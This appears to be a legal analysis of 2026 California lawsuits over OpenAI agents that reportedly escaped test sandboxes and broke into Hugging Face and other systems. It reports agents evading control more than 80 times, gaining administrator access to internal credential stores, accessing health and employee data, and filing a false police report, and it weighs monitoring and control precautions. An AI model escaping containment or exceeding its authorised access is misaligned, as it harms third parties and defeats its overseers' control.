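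LASST might try to combine what different OpenAI employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed this for a bank whose employees each knew part of the facts. In *United States v. Science Applications International* (2010), another federal appeals court rejected the method as a way to prove that a company knew it was making false claims. Combining employees' knowledge would help LASST show that OpenAI knew its agents had escaped, but it would not help show that OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face break-in if no employee had noticed any part of it.

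LASST's lawyers have since made the claim of actual knowledge harder to believe. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint, which Whitmer and Harrow filed with others in November, they wrote that OpenAI "did not discover" the hack "until days after it happened." That suit has different plaintiffs, so the statement does not bind LASST, but OpenAI could still use it effectively.

### Whether willful blindness is enough

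LASST alleges in the alternative that OpenAI avoided finding out. The US Supreme Court set a demanding test for this in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. The defendant must have believed that a fact was highly probable and taken deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Taking an unjustified risk is not enough. A California court interpreting a state hacking law could choose a different test, but it would probably start with this one.

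LASST has some evidence for the first part, because OpenAI let the test continue after the June alert and restarted the tests after the July outage. A judge or jury might infer that somebody expected another escape, though expecting agents to get online again is different from expecting them to attack someone.

The second part is harder to prove because LASST would need evidence that someone left off the software for monitoring the agents' reasoning *in order not to know*. Carelessness, cost or a belief that the sandbox was secure would be a more innocent explanation. The repairs that OpenAI made before resuming the tests also count against LASST on this part.

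The Model Penal Code, a set of model criminal laws that many states have drawn on, defines knowledge in a way that is more helpful to LASST. Under the code, a person knows a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it is true, unless they actually believe it is false. LASST would not have to prove deliberate avoidance. But California has not adopted the code, and LASST would still need to show that somebody thought a break-in was highly probable.

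The gap is narrow in California's own complaint, which alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Ignoring those signs could amount to willful blindness, but missing them would be carelessness at most. OpenAI's admission that early signals "should have" led to a faster response also suggests carelessness, which would help a negligence claim more than this one.

LASST could also rely on what AI developers know in general. In the November suit, its lawyers allege that developers know there is "no reliable method to control their AI systems." A court is unlikely to accept such general knowledge as enough, because a developer would then count as knowingly committing almost any offense its agents later committed. Carmakers know that some of their cars will crash, but they do not knowingly cause each crash.

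The warnings before the hack probably make willful blindness plausible enough for the claim to survive an early challenge (a demurrer), and LASST could then seek OpenAI's internal messages. On the public evidence alone, LASST would probably fail to prove actual knowledge and struggle to prove willful blindness.

### Whether banning a defense can prove knowledge

Section 1714.46 might seem to fill this gap because it forbids a defense based on autonomy. If OpenAI says that it did not know what its agents were doing, it is relying on their autonomy.

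LASST also has to prove knowledge, and if LASST fails to, OpenAI does not need a defense. OpenAI could accept full responsibility for causing the break-in and still say that nobody at the company knew about it. Section 1714.46 stops OpenAI from using the agents' choices to deny that it *caused* the access, but it does not make those choices count as knowledge.

The best argument for a broader reading comes from Krell's explanation of the bill. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses quoted her as wanting a legal entity to be "held to account if AI is shown to violate the law." That aim would often fail for laws that require knowledge, because a developer is likely to know less as its AI acts more independently.

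But the same analysis is mostly about negligence, and it presents the bill as a way to preserve existing principles of responsibility. A plaintiff suing for negligence does not have to prove knowledge, so senators had little reason to consider how the bill would affect claims under a law like CDAFA. They also did not write that an AI's knowledge counts as its developer's, though they could have. OpenAI therefore has the better argument on this point.

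### Whether LASST suffered "harm to the plaintiff"

Section 1714.46 bars the autonomy defense only when the AI allegedly harmed the plaintiff. LASST claims lost staff time as its harm. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST's staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators, civil society and the public, and gave three briefings.

The statute does not limit "harm" to physical damage or a break-in to the plaintiff's computers, so lost working time could qualify. But LASST chose to spend that time, and OpenAI could argue that the agents harmed Hugging Face and that LASST's own decision to respond caused its loss. Section 1714.46 expressly allows arguments about causation, and this one does not blame the AI.

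The judge may largely settle this question when deciding whether LASST can bring a UCL claim at all, since LASST must show that it lost money or property. If the judge accepts its staff time as that kind of loss, it would be odd to decide that the same loss was not a harm. Otherwise, the suit is likely to end before section 1714.46 matters.

LASST might not lose much even if the section did not apply. OpenAI could then argue that its AI had acted autonomously, but it would still need to persuade a court that this excuses the company, and nobody seems to have done that before AB 316.

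### The separate claim that OpenAI acted unfairly

LASST also says that OpenAI's practices were unfair. This argument avoids the problem of knowledge, because an unfair practice does not have to break another law and the UCL itself does not require intent. In *Cortez v. Purolator* (2000), the California Supreme Court described UCL liability as strict. But courts disagree about what "unfair" means.

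*Cel-Tech* gave a fairly strict definition for disputes between competitors, based on harm to competition and the policy of antitrust law. LASST does not compete with OpenAI, so that definition does not fit. The court left other cases open, and lower courts have developed three tests for consumer suits. LASST is not an ordinary consumer either, so the judge has some freedom.

Under the balancing test, which a court of appeal applied in *South Bay Chevrolet v. General Motors Acceptance Corp.* (1999), the judge weighs the harm a practice does against its usefulness. OpenAI can defend the tests much more easily than the lack of monitoring, so LASST would do best to attack the lack of monitoring without disputing the value of the tests.

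Under the stricter test in *Bardin v. DaimlerChrysler* (2006), the plaintiff must connect the alleged unfairness to a policy in a specific law. LASST could use CDAFA, in which the Legislature declared that protecting computer systems is vital to privacy and to businesses and government agencies. OpenAI could answer that legislators chose to forbid only knowing intrusions, and that LASST should not be able to avoid that limit by calling an unknowing one unfair. This objection is serious, but *Cel-Tech* partly answers it. Under that decision, conduct is safe from a claim of unfairness only if the Legislature has permitted it, not merely because the Legislature hasn't made it unlawful. CDAFA does not permit companies to let their software break into other people's computers by accident.

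*Camacho v. Automobile Club of Southern California* (2006) borrowed a legal test from federal consumer law. The injury must be substantial, its victims must have been unable to reasonably avoid it, and the benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it. This test fits LASST's complaint that OpenAI was "externalizing the harms" of its decisions. Zick quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok, who similarly says that a laboratory test which imposes costs on third parties is "a classic externality." Hugging Face had no say in whether OpenAI ran the laboratory test. OpenAI might reply that companies can protect themselves with better security, as it urged them to do in its open letter on cyber defense, but that would be an awkward argument to make to a company harmed by OpenAI's own agents.

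The California Supreme Court acknowledged the disagreement over these tests in *Nationwide Biweekly v. Superior Court* (2020) but did not resolve it. It held that a judge, not a jury, should decide the UCL claims in that case, partly because deciding what is unfair requires the kind of flexible weighing of interests that judges have traditionally done. LASST's unfairness claim will therefore depend heavily on which test one judge in San Francisco chooses. Under the balancing test or the *Camacho* test, LASST could win this part of the case even if nobody at OpenAI knew about the break-in until it was over.

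## Whether LASST may sue, and what a court could order

OpenAI's agents took nothing from LASST, but LASST has to show that it lost money or property because of the hack before a judge will consider whether OpenAI behaved unlawfully or unfairly. If LASST can't show this, OpenAI can end the suit without a ruling on what its staff knew.

### What a private plaintiff must have lost

Until 2004, anybody could bring a UCL suit on behalf of the general public. The company in *Stop Youth Addiction*, for example, had lost nothing when it sued over cigarette sales. Some law firms abused this freedom by accusing thousands of small businesses of trivial violations and offering to settle for a few thousand dollars each. Voters responded by passing Proposition 64. *Reliance Is Not Enough* (2009), a note to clients from the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the measure as an effort to curtail frivolous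 suits by private plaintiffs and their lawyers.

According to the law firm Gibson Dunn, a private plaintiff must now show a real injury (an "injury in fact") and a loss of money or property "as a result of" the practice it challenges. Public officials do not have to show such an injury, so the rule does not affect the California Attorney General's suit over the hack, which CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) reported in November.

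The leading case on what counts as a loss is *Kwikset Corp. v. Superior Court* (2011), which concerned a manufacturer that labeled its locksets "Made in U.S.A." although some of the parts came from abroad. James Benson, a customer, had already won at trial when voters passed Proposition 64, and he had to amend his complaint to say that he would not have bought the locks without the label. An appeals court ruled against him, but the California Supreme Court reversed the ruling by five votes to two, according to Pillsbury, because Benson had spent money that he would otherwise have kept.

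Under *Kwikset*, a plaintiff must show an economic injury caused by the challenged practice. The injury can be as small as an "identifiable trifle," a phrase the court borrowed from federal law. A commentary published by the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, said the decision had considerably loosened the requirement.

*Kwikset* also rejected a rule that would have stopped LASST immediately. Several courts had let plaintiffs sue only over losses eligible for restitution, which is the return of money or property that the defendant took. OpenAI received nothing from LASST that it could return. UCL Practitioner's *Kwikset expressly disapproves Buckland and Citizens of Humanity on restitution issue* (2011) singled out this part of the decision.

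### The doctors' case against Aetna

Unlike Benson, LASST is not suing as a customer. The decision that helps LASST most concerns a group of doctors who claimed much the same kind of loss as LASST does.

Aetna, a health insurer, had a policy of limiting out-of-network referrals by doctors in its network. Doctors who made such referrals risked losing their contracts, according to Horvitz & Levy's *CMA's standing to sue health insurer under the UCL* (2026). The California Medical Association, which represents physicians, sued Aetna under the UCL. Gibson Dunn reports that the association had diverted more than 200 hours of staff time to responding to the policy, which included preparing a letter to state regulators.

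Aetna replied that the policy applied to individual doctors and had cost the association nothing. According to the California Supreme Court, the trial judge held that diverting resources was not enough to give an organization standing, and an appeals court agreed.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed in July 2023. Justice Evans's opinion in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc* (2023) accepted that staff time has economic value to the organization that pays for it. Horvitz & Levy's *Justice Evans's first opinion for the court broadens UCL standing* (2023) quotes the test, under which an organization has standing if, "in furtherance of a bona fide, preexisting mission," it incurs costs to respond to what it sees as unfair competition that threatens the mission. Those costs must be independent of UCL litigation and preparations for it. The organization need not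 be the defendant's competitor or customer.

The court found only that the evidence raised a factual dispute about the association's standing, which a trial would have to resolve. Evans also noted that a membership organization must have an injury of its own and can't rely on its members' injuries. In *Amalgamated Transit Union v. Superior Court* (2009), the same court had refused to let unions sue on UCL claims that workers had assigned to them. LASST therefore could not have gained standing by persuading Hugging Face to assign it a claim.

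### LASST's dozens of hours

According to the complaint, the hack "required" LASST to divert resources from its normal activities, as Ordonez and Zahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. LASST says it lost dozens of hours of staff time, during which it gave three briefings on the incident. This is much less than the doctors' 200 hours, but the amount should not matter. If LASST spent 50 hours at $80 an hour, it lost $4,000, presumably far more than Benson paid for his locks.

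LASST can also show that its mission predates the dispute, because it had spent much of 2025 campaigning over who would control OpenAI.

It is less clear that the hack *threatened* this mission. Aetna's policy was still in force while the doctors' group worked against it, but the attack on Hugging Face was over before the public heard of it, so no briefing could have stopped it. OpenAI could argue that the hack gave LASST an opportunity to pursue its mission, since people pay more attention to warnings about AI after an AI does something alarming. LASST's best answer is that it is challenging the way OpenAI runs its tests, and that its briefings were about the danger of another escape. This answer seems right, because an organization that promotes safety can reasonably treat unsafe conduct as a threat to its work.

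OpenAI also objects that LASST closely resembles the kind of plaintiff voters wanted to exclude when they passed Proposition 64. One stated purpose of the measure was to stop private lawyers from suing without an injured client, and LASST is a group of lawyers acting as its own client. In the Aetna case, the court called the doctors' group "far from the type of disinterested plaintiff" that the measure was meant to exclude. A judge might be less generous to LASST, because its normal activity is legal advocacy.

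But a legal advocacy group has succeeded with this argument before. In *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. LT Napa Partners* (2015), an appeals court let the group proceed with its suit against a restaurant that allegedly served foie gras despite a state ban on its sale. The group had diverted staff and money to investigating the restaurant. LASST also seeks no compensation, unlike the firms that provoked Proposition 64, which mainly wanted settlements.

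### Time spent preparing the suit, and time LASST would have spent anyway

Russell, Martino and Levicoff (2023) wrote in *Standing Issues Prevail In Wake Of Calif. Competition Ruling* that the Aetna decision left several questions open. One that could trouble LASST is how to separate its public education from its preparations to sue.

Suppose a LASST lawyer spent 20 hours reading the August reports on the hack, then used the same notes for a briefing and for the complaint. Under Aetna, the cost of preparing a lawsuit is excluded, but the lawyer would have needed to read the reports for the briefing even if LASST had never sued. A sensible judge would count only the hours LASST would have spent without the suit. LASST faces this problem because it filed less than five weeks after the reports appeared, and its briefings covered the legal issues as well as the facts.

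If LASST had already decided to sue when it began the briefings, OpenAI could argue that they were part of the litigation campaign. LASST would have a stronger case with evidence that regulators or other nonprofits had asked for its help. Even if a judge excluded most of the hours, a few might be enough for standing under *Kwikset*.

Time that LASST would have spent on similar work anyway is harder to count as a loss. If LASST had planned to spend those 20 hours on a brief about dangerous pathogen research and had to postpone it, it would have lost the use of its staff for that project, even though its payroll stayed the same. But if LASST had already scheduled a briefing on AI agents and made Hugging Face its main example, the hack would have changed what the lawyer talked about without taking any extra staff time. LASST would then have lost nothing "as a result of" OpenAI's conduct.

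LASST's actual position could be anywhere between these. It alleges that the hours came from "other projects," which is probably enough to get past a demurrer. After that, OpenAI could ask for summary judgment, which a judge can grant without a trial when the evidence leaves no real factual dispute. LASST would then need calendars, budgets or testimony showing which projects it had delayed.

Because LASST claims staff time as its injury, OpenAI now has a legitimate reason to ask for records of how LASST's staff spend their time. That could be uncomfortable for LASST, which OpenAI had already subpoenaed once in the Musk case.

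### Why LASST is better off in state court

A year after the Aetna decision, the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a similar argument in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). Doctors and medical groups opposed to abortion had challenged the Food and Drug Administration's decisions to make the abortion drug mifepristone easier to get. The groups argued that they had standing because they had diverted money and time to studies, petitions and public education. The court held that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and advocating against something it opposes.

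The groups had relied on *Havens Realty*, a 1982 housing discrimination case that Kent's lawyers also invoked against PoolTogether. One plaintiff in *Havens* was a nonprofit that helped people find housing, and the landlord's false information had directly interfered with that service. The Supreme Court declined to extend *Havens* to groups that had spent money only on opposing a policy.

LASST's briefings look much more like the medical groups' public education than the housing nonprofit's service. OpenAI did not lie to LASST or stop it from advising anyone. LASST would very probably lose on standing in federal court, so it almost had to sue in San Francisco Superior Court.

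OpenAI would struggle to move the case to federal court. LASST brought only a state-law claim. Federal courts can hear some state-law disputes between parties from different states, but a defendant generally can't move such a case to federal court when it is based in the state where the plaintiff sued. OpenAI is based in San Francisco. Even if OpenAI succeeded, a federal judge who found that LASST lacked standing would have to send the case back to state court.

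OpenAI can still use *Hippocratic Medicine* as an argument about California law. Proposition 64's statement of purpose refers to injury "under the standing requirements of the United States Constitution," and in *Kwikset* the court acknowledged that voters had adopted the federal meaning of injury in fact. The California Medical Association (2021) also framed the issue in terms of Article III of the US Constitution when it asked the state Supreme Court to hear its case against Aetna. If California's rule follows the federal rule, and the federal rule has become stricter, the Aetna decision may be out of date.

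This is OpenAI's best argument on standing, but a trial judge can't accept it unless the California Supreme Court overrules its own decision, which was unanimous. The argument could succeed on appeal, especially if the higher courts considered LASST's injury slight. LASST could answer that Aetna also rested on California's separate requirement of lost money or property, which staff time satisfies regardless of how federal courts now define injury.

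### What LASST is asking for

The UCL does not provide damages, as the California Supreme Court confirmed in *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003). A private plaintiff can get restitution or an injunction, and LASST has no claim to restitution. LASST therefore gives up less than it may seem by not claiming damages.

According to Lotz and Bot Mutiny, LASST wants orders forbidding the two OpenAI defendants from:

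- knowingly accessing computers without authorization, or causing such access, "themselves or through artificial intelligence agents" that they develop, deploy, modify or use
- "engaging in unlawful or unfair business practices"
- knowingly using an unfair practice "that threatens serious harm on the public"

These orders would mainly protect other people, since LASST does not say that the agents are likely to attack its own computers. That should not be a problem if LASST has standing. In *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), the California Supreme Court held that a private plaintiff who meets the requirements of Proposition 64 may ask for an injunction to protect the general public without bringing a class action.

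The second order is the weakest because OpenAI must already obey the law, and repeating that duty would not specify what it must change. In *NLRB v. Express Publishing* (1941), the US Supreme Court refused to let a labor regulator order an employer to obey the whole statute merely because of one violation. California courts likewise expect an injunction to be clear enough for the defendant to know what it forbids. The third order has the same problem, because OpenAI would have to guess which practices a judge might later call unfair.

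### Whether an order against knowing access would add anything

The first order is clearer, but it closely repeats the hacking law, and courts traditionally do not issue injunctions to enforce criminal laws. The UCL makes an exception, so a judge could grant this order. It would have some practical effect.

If OpenAI broke the order, LASST could return to the same court without starting another lawsuit. The order would state that OpenAI must not use its agents to break in, which would leave less room to argue about whose conduct a break-in was. OpenAI's executives would have more reason to take a warning like the June alert seriously if ignoring it might bring them before a judge.

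OpenAI's best objection is that the order would probably not have prevented the July hack. On the public evidence, nobody at the company knew that the agents were breaking into Hugging Face until it was over. If that is correct, OpenAI could have been under this injunction in July without violating it. Whitmer wants developers to change how they build and test their systems, but an order against *knowing* access might encourage this only indirectly.

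LASST could ask the judge to leave out the word "knowingly." But if developers cannot reliably control their AI systems, as LASST's lawyers allege in the November suit, OpenAI could be sure of obeying an absolute ban only by not running capable agents at all. A judge might well think such a ban went too far for a claim based on a law against knowing intrusions.

An order requiring particular precautions would be more useful. A judge could require OpenAI to monitor agents' reasoning during hacking tests, to stop a test when agents escape, and to get a senior employee's approval before restarting it. The complaint seems to allow for such an order. Ordonez and Zahn report that LASST wants changes to what it considers unsafe development practices, and LASST also asks for any other relief the court thinks proper.

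The UCL lets a judge issue any order necessary to prevent an unlawful or unfair practice. In *Consumers Union v. Alta-Dena Certified Dairy* (1992), an appeals court upheld an order that a dairy warn customers about the risks of raw milk. The unfairness claim would support an order for such precautions better than the hacking claim would, because LASST could win the unfairness claim without proving that OpenAI knew about the intrusion.

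OpenAI could respond that judges should not supervise AI research. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), an appeals court refused to let a UCL suit over nursing home staffing proceed, because the judge would have had to do a regulator's work. Deciding how much monitoring is enough for each new model would be at least as difficult. But a judge who required OpenAI to keep using precautions it had already adopted would not have to invent technical standards, and OpenAI would find it hard to call those precautions impractical.

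### How a judge would enforce the order

Before LASST could enforce an order, it would have to find out that OpenAI had violated it. OpenAI itself took a week after the July intrusion to connect the incident to its own agents, and an advocacy group without access to the company's systems would have more difficulty. Unless the order required OpenAI to report escapes, LASST would depend on victims, journalists and the company's own announcements.

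LASST would then have to show that OpenAI knew of the order, could have obeyed it, and willfully did not. California treats contempt of court as similar to a crime, so LASST would have to prove all this beyond reasonable doubt, a higher standard than it must meet to win the injunction. It would be fairly straightforward to prove that OpenAI had skipped a required monitoring step, but proving that somebody at the company knew about an intrusion would involve the same difficulties as in the present case.

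The usual punishment for contempt is at most $1,000 and five days in jail for each act. A separate provision of the UCL sets a civil penalty of up to $6,000 for each intentional violation of an injunction, but only public officials can collect it. If a court had counted each of the roughly 700 agents as one violation, OpenAI could have owed at most $4.2 million under that provision. That is very little for a company of its size. Much of the pressure would therefore come from publicity and the risk that a judge would impose stricter terms.

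### Whether OpenAI has already removed the need

An injunction is meant to prevent future harm, so LASST must show that conduct similar to what it alleges is likely to happen again. In *Madrid v. Perot Systems* (2005), an appeals court refused to allow a UCL claim for an injunction over alleged manipulation of California's electricity market because the plaintiff had not shown a threat that the conduct would continue.

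OpenAI has a good case that a court order is unnecessary, because it had already improved its security and monitoring before LASST sued. In late September it also held back its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Sunil (2026), in *OpenAI sued over AI agents' alleged hack of Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI had canceled the release because the model fell short on "scope and authorization," among other things, while Ordonez and Zahn described the release as paused. Withholding a model because it may exceed its instructions suggests that OpenAI will be careful without being ordered to.

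LASST can use the same fact to argue that OpenAI had not fixed the underlying problem, since its newest model still did not reliably stay within its instructions two months after the hack. OpenAI also adopted its precautions voluntarily and could relax them when a competitor released something better. In *Robinson v. U-Haul* (2016), an appeals court upheld an injunction against a clause in U-Haul's contracts even though the company said it had stopped using the clause. But U-Haul had changed its practice only after the lawsuit began, so OpenAI is in a stronger position.

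The other intrusions in the complaint happened before OpenAI tightened its security. The attack on RubyGems was in May, and Bot Mutiny dates an intrusion into an Australian Medicare website to June. They show that the July intrusion was not a one-off, but not whether the new measures work. Evidence of an escape since August would help LASST much more. Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of other possible examples of problematic behavior by AI agents, but these cover more than one company and may include many minor incidents.

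LASST's case for an injunction seems strongest if it asks the judge to order OpenAI to keep its new monitoring. The order would burden OpenAI little if it already plans to keep the monitoring, and would protect outsiders if OpenAI changed its mind.

### Attorneys' fees

LASST also wants OpenAI to pay its legal costs. Each side in a US lawsuit usually pays its own lawyers, and the UCL does not change this. But section 1021.5 of California's Code of Civil Procedure lets a judge award fees to a successful party that has enforced an important public right and significantly benefited the public. The judge must also consider whether private enforcement was necessary. OpenAI could argue that it was unnecessary because the Attorney General also sued, although LASST filed first.

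LASST might recover attorney's fees even without a judgment. In *Graham v. DaimlerChrysler* (2004), the California Supreme Court allowed an award when a lawsuit with some merit had prompted the defendant to make the change the plaintiff wanted. The plaintiff must also have reasonably tried to settle before suing. LASST could not take credit for precautions that OpenAI adopted in July and August. It would have a better claim to fees if OpenAI agreed to outside audits of its hacking tests while the case was pending.

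LASST is partly representing itself, which also complicates any award of attorney's fees. The California Supreme Court refused fees to a law firm that had represented itself in *Trope v. Katz* (1995), but allowed them to a company that had used its in-house lawyers in *PLCM Group v. Drexler* (2000). Both cases concerned fees under contracts. LASST is an organization of lawyers, like the firm in *Trope*, but its staff lawyers work for an employer with a mission of its own, like those in *PLCM*. Gerstein Harrow is a separate firm and would not have this problem.

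## The November 2026 suits by nonprofits and by California

On 12 November, six weeks after LASST sued OpenAI over a single hack by the company's agents, LASST's lawyers helped four other nonprofits bring a much larger case. The nonprofits are asking the San Francisco Superior Court to stop five AI developers from building more capable models. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, filed a suit in the same court on 16 November over the Hugging Face hack and similar incidents.

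### The parties to the November suit

The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They are online safety and consumer advocacy groups, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (2026). Public Citizen, which Ralph Nader founded in 1971, is the best known.

The nonprofits are suing seven organizations that belong to five businesses: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Like LASST, they named both OpenAI and the foundation that controls it. They also named two SpaceX companies, both called SpaceX Super Intelligence.

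The first lawyer listed on the complaint is Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey who now has his own firm, Platkin LLP. Because he is not licensed in California, he needs the court's permission to appear and has to work with a lawyer who is licensed there. Jason Harrow of Gerstein Harrow and Tyler Whitmer of LASST both are.

LASST is counsel in this case, not a plaintiff. One of OpenAI's better objections to the September suit, that LASST is a group of lawyers acting as its own client, therefore doesn't apply here.

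### The five practices

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their own successors
- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
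- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The claim about hacking most resembles the September suit and is probably the easiest to win, because California already forbids knowingly breaking into other people's computers. But it may not cover the best-known example, the hacking at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never released the prototype that did most of it. The nonprofits will need the judge to accept that running a model in an internal test counts as "deploying" it.

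Escapes are also well documented, but they are not necessarily illegal. An agent that leaves its sandbox and reads a few public websites has broken its developer's rules but may not have broken any law.

The claims about AGI and self-improvement are much harder to win. No California statute forbids companies from building AGI or letting AI systems do AI research. In 2025 the Legislature passed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The developers can argue that legislators considered this work and chose to regulate it rather than ban it. This may not defeat the claims by itself, since SB 53 does not expressly permit anyone to build AGI, but it weakens the argument that state law already prohibits it.

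### Why the nonprofits rely on public nuisance

In California, a public nuisance is something that harms health or interferes with the use of property, and that affects a community or a considerable number of people at once. Foul smoke from a factory is a typical example. The nonprofits say the developers endanger public health and interfere with people's use of their property, including computer systems.

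The title of the complaint mentions only the UCL, so the nonprofits seem to be using nuisance law as LASST uses the hacking law, to show that a business practice is unlawful. They have a good reason, because a private person can normally sue over a public nuisance only after suffering a special injury, different from the harm to everyone else. A nonprofit whose staff had to change their plans would struggle to show that. Under the UCL, it may only have to show that it lost money or property. The developers will probably call this an attempt to get around the special-injury requirement.

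Nuisance also suits the available evidence better than the hacking law does. LASST's biggest difficulty in September was showing that OpenAI knew about a particular break-in. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held three companies liable for a public nuisance because they or their predecessors had promoted lead paint for home interiors while knowing it was dangerous. The governments that sued did not have to show whose paint was in which house. If a judge applied this approach to AI, a developer that knew its agents tended to break into other people's systems might be liable even if it learned of each intrusion only afterwards.

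The developers can answer with *In re Firearm Cases* (2005), in which another appeals court rejected claims that California cities and counties brought against gun makers under the UCL and nuisance law. The local governments had not shown that the makers' business practices put guns into criminals' hands. That precedent threatens the nonprofits' allegations about bioweapons more than those about hacking, because somebody would have to misuse a model to make a bioweapon, whereas the developers' own agents did the hacking.

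The claims about future catastrophes face a further problem, because those harms have not happened yet, whereas the lead paint was already on people's walls. In *Koll-Irvine Center v. County of Orange* (1994), property owners near an airport sued because they feared its fuel tanks would explode, and an appeals court held that fear of a future injury could not support a private nuisance claim. A court might be more flexible about a public nuisance, particularly because the UCL lets judges stop a business that only "proposes to engage" in an unlawful practice. But the nonprofits would still have to persuade a judge that the next generation of models is dangerous enough to be a nuisance before anyone has built it.

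### The executives' own warnings

The nonprofits take much of their evidence of danger from the people who run the companies. In the complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs quote Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world." They also cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who estimated a roughly 25% risk that the future of AI will go "really, really badly." Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, compared developing AI to "summoning the demon," and researchers at Google DeepMind wrote that AGI could cause harms that "permanently destroy humanity."

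Some of these statements are poor evidence against the companies the nonprofits are suing. Altman made his remark before OpenAI's launch in December 2015, and Musk made his in 2014, when SpaceX had no AI business.

The most useful statement is also the newest, made two days before the suit, when Anthropic amended the registration statement for its planned share offering. According to the complaint, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident might do more damage than the entire insurance industry could cover. Companies disclose even remote dangers in such documents, partly to protect themselves against suits by disappointed shareholders, so a judge should not read the warning as a prediction. But after formally warning investors of the danger, Anthropic would find it awkward to tell a court that it is imaginary.

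The warnings are good evidence that the developers know about the risks, which is what mattered in the lead paint case, but much weaker evidence that any particular company's next model would cause a disaster. Amodei's 25% estimate covers AI as a whole, including systems Anthropic has no part in, and does not measure how much the risk would fall if these five developers stopped.

The record of actual harm is also uneven. Apart from the Hugging Face hack, the nonprofits open with four examples:

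- an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library
- unauthorized access to an Australian healthcare database
- a false report to the Philadelphia police
- a bypassed paywall around Georgia's vote counts

These incidents range from a serious privacy breach to something many newspaper readers have done. OpenAI's models were responsible for the first two and Anthropic's for the others. None involved models from Google, Meta or SpaceX, so those companies can reasonably ask what their own models have done.

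### How the two LASST cases compare

| | September suit | November suit |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff | LASST | Four nonprofits, with LASST among their lawyers |
| Defendants | OpenAI's company and foundation | Seven organizations in five businesses |
| Conduct | The Hugging Face hack | Five practices, including the development of AGI |
| Law behind the UCL claim | California's hacking law | Public nuisance law, at least in part |
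| Claimed injury | Dozens of hours of staff time | Resources redirected from planned work |
| Order sought | No knowing break-ins, and no unlawful or unfair practices | No development or deployment of more capable models |

Both cases depend on the Aetna decision, which let an organization count diverted staff time as a loss. The nonprofits have one advantage over LASST, which is that they had missions other than legal work. Public Citizen, for example, has campaigned on dangerous products for decades. The court should need only one plaintiff with standing to reach the merits.

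The nonprofits are in a weaker position on causation than LASST, which can point to one event and the hours it spent responding. They say that advancing AI capabilities forced them to redirect their resources, according to Australasian Lawyer. Meta could argue that it caused no loss to a nonprofit that spent a month responding to OpenAI's hacks. It would help the nonprofits to keep separate records of their work on each company.

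The order the plaintiffs want is the hardest part of the case to win. It would bar the defendants from developing or deploying more capable systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). It would also bar AI systems from conducting or directing, on their own, research into such systems.

Judges usually try to fit an injunction to the wrong they have found. If a judge found that Anthropic's agents keep getting into government websites, the judge would most naturally order Anthropic to keep them out, perhaps by cutting off their internet access during tests. An order to stop training a better model would be much harder to justify, especially if Anthropic kept that model offline.

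The judge would also have to decide what "more capable" means. A new model might be better at chemistry, worse at hacking, and more reliable at following instructions. An order blocking its release could leave the public using an older model that was more likely to misbehave.

The nonprofits' best reply is that no lesser order would work. They allege that the developers have no reliable way to control their systems. If that is true, a developer ordered to keep its agents out of other people's computers could not promise to comply. In the September suit, this is a reason for a judge to avoid a strict order, because OpenAI could obey it only by not running capable agents. The nonprofits want the court to impose that result.

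Suing all five developers together also makes some sense. A company that stops by itself loses ground to its competitors, and companies that agree to stop together may get into legal trouble. According to Bot Mutiny, CBS News reported on another suit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. A court order would bind all the defendants without any agreement between them, but it would not bind developers the nonprofits did not sue.

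Meta declined to comment on the suit and the other developers did not immediately respond, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Tuoi Tre News.

A complete halt seems very unlikely. The nonprofits are more likely to win an order about hacking or escapes, probably only against OpenAI and Anthropic.

### California's suit against OpenAI

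Bonta's suit is narrower than the nonprofits' but wider than LASST's. It names only OpenAI's company and foundation as defendants. Bonta accuses them of creating a public nuisance and of breaking the UCL, partly by misleading people about how safely OpenAI tested its models.

Besides the Hugging Face attack, his list of incidents includes intrusions at RubyGems, the German site DseWiki and Wikipedia's operator, the Wikimedia Foundation, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*. Agents also took data from Australian government websites. Inside OpenAI, they got administrator access to important systems, including the one that stores the company's passwords and keys. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organizations that its agents entered their systems, and some agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses.

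Bonta, the California Attorney General, called the Hugging Face hack "only one of 80 known incidents," according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), which could suggest 80 similar attacks. His complaint claims more carefully that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of those agents may never have accessed anyone else's computer. The figure still helps Bonta, because a company that has lost control of its agents 80 times would struggle to claim that another escape surprised it. How much it helps depends on when the incidents came to light, since any discovered after the Hugging Face hack may be weak evidence of what OpenAI expected beforehand.

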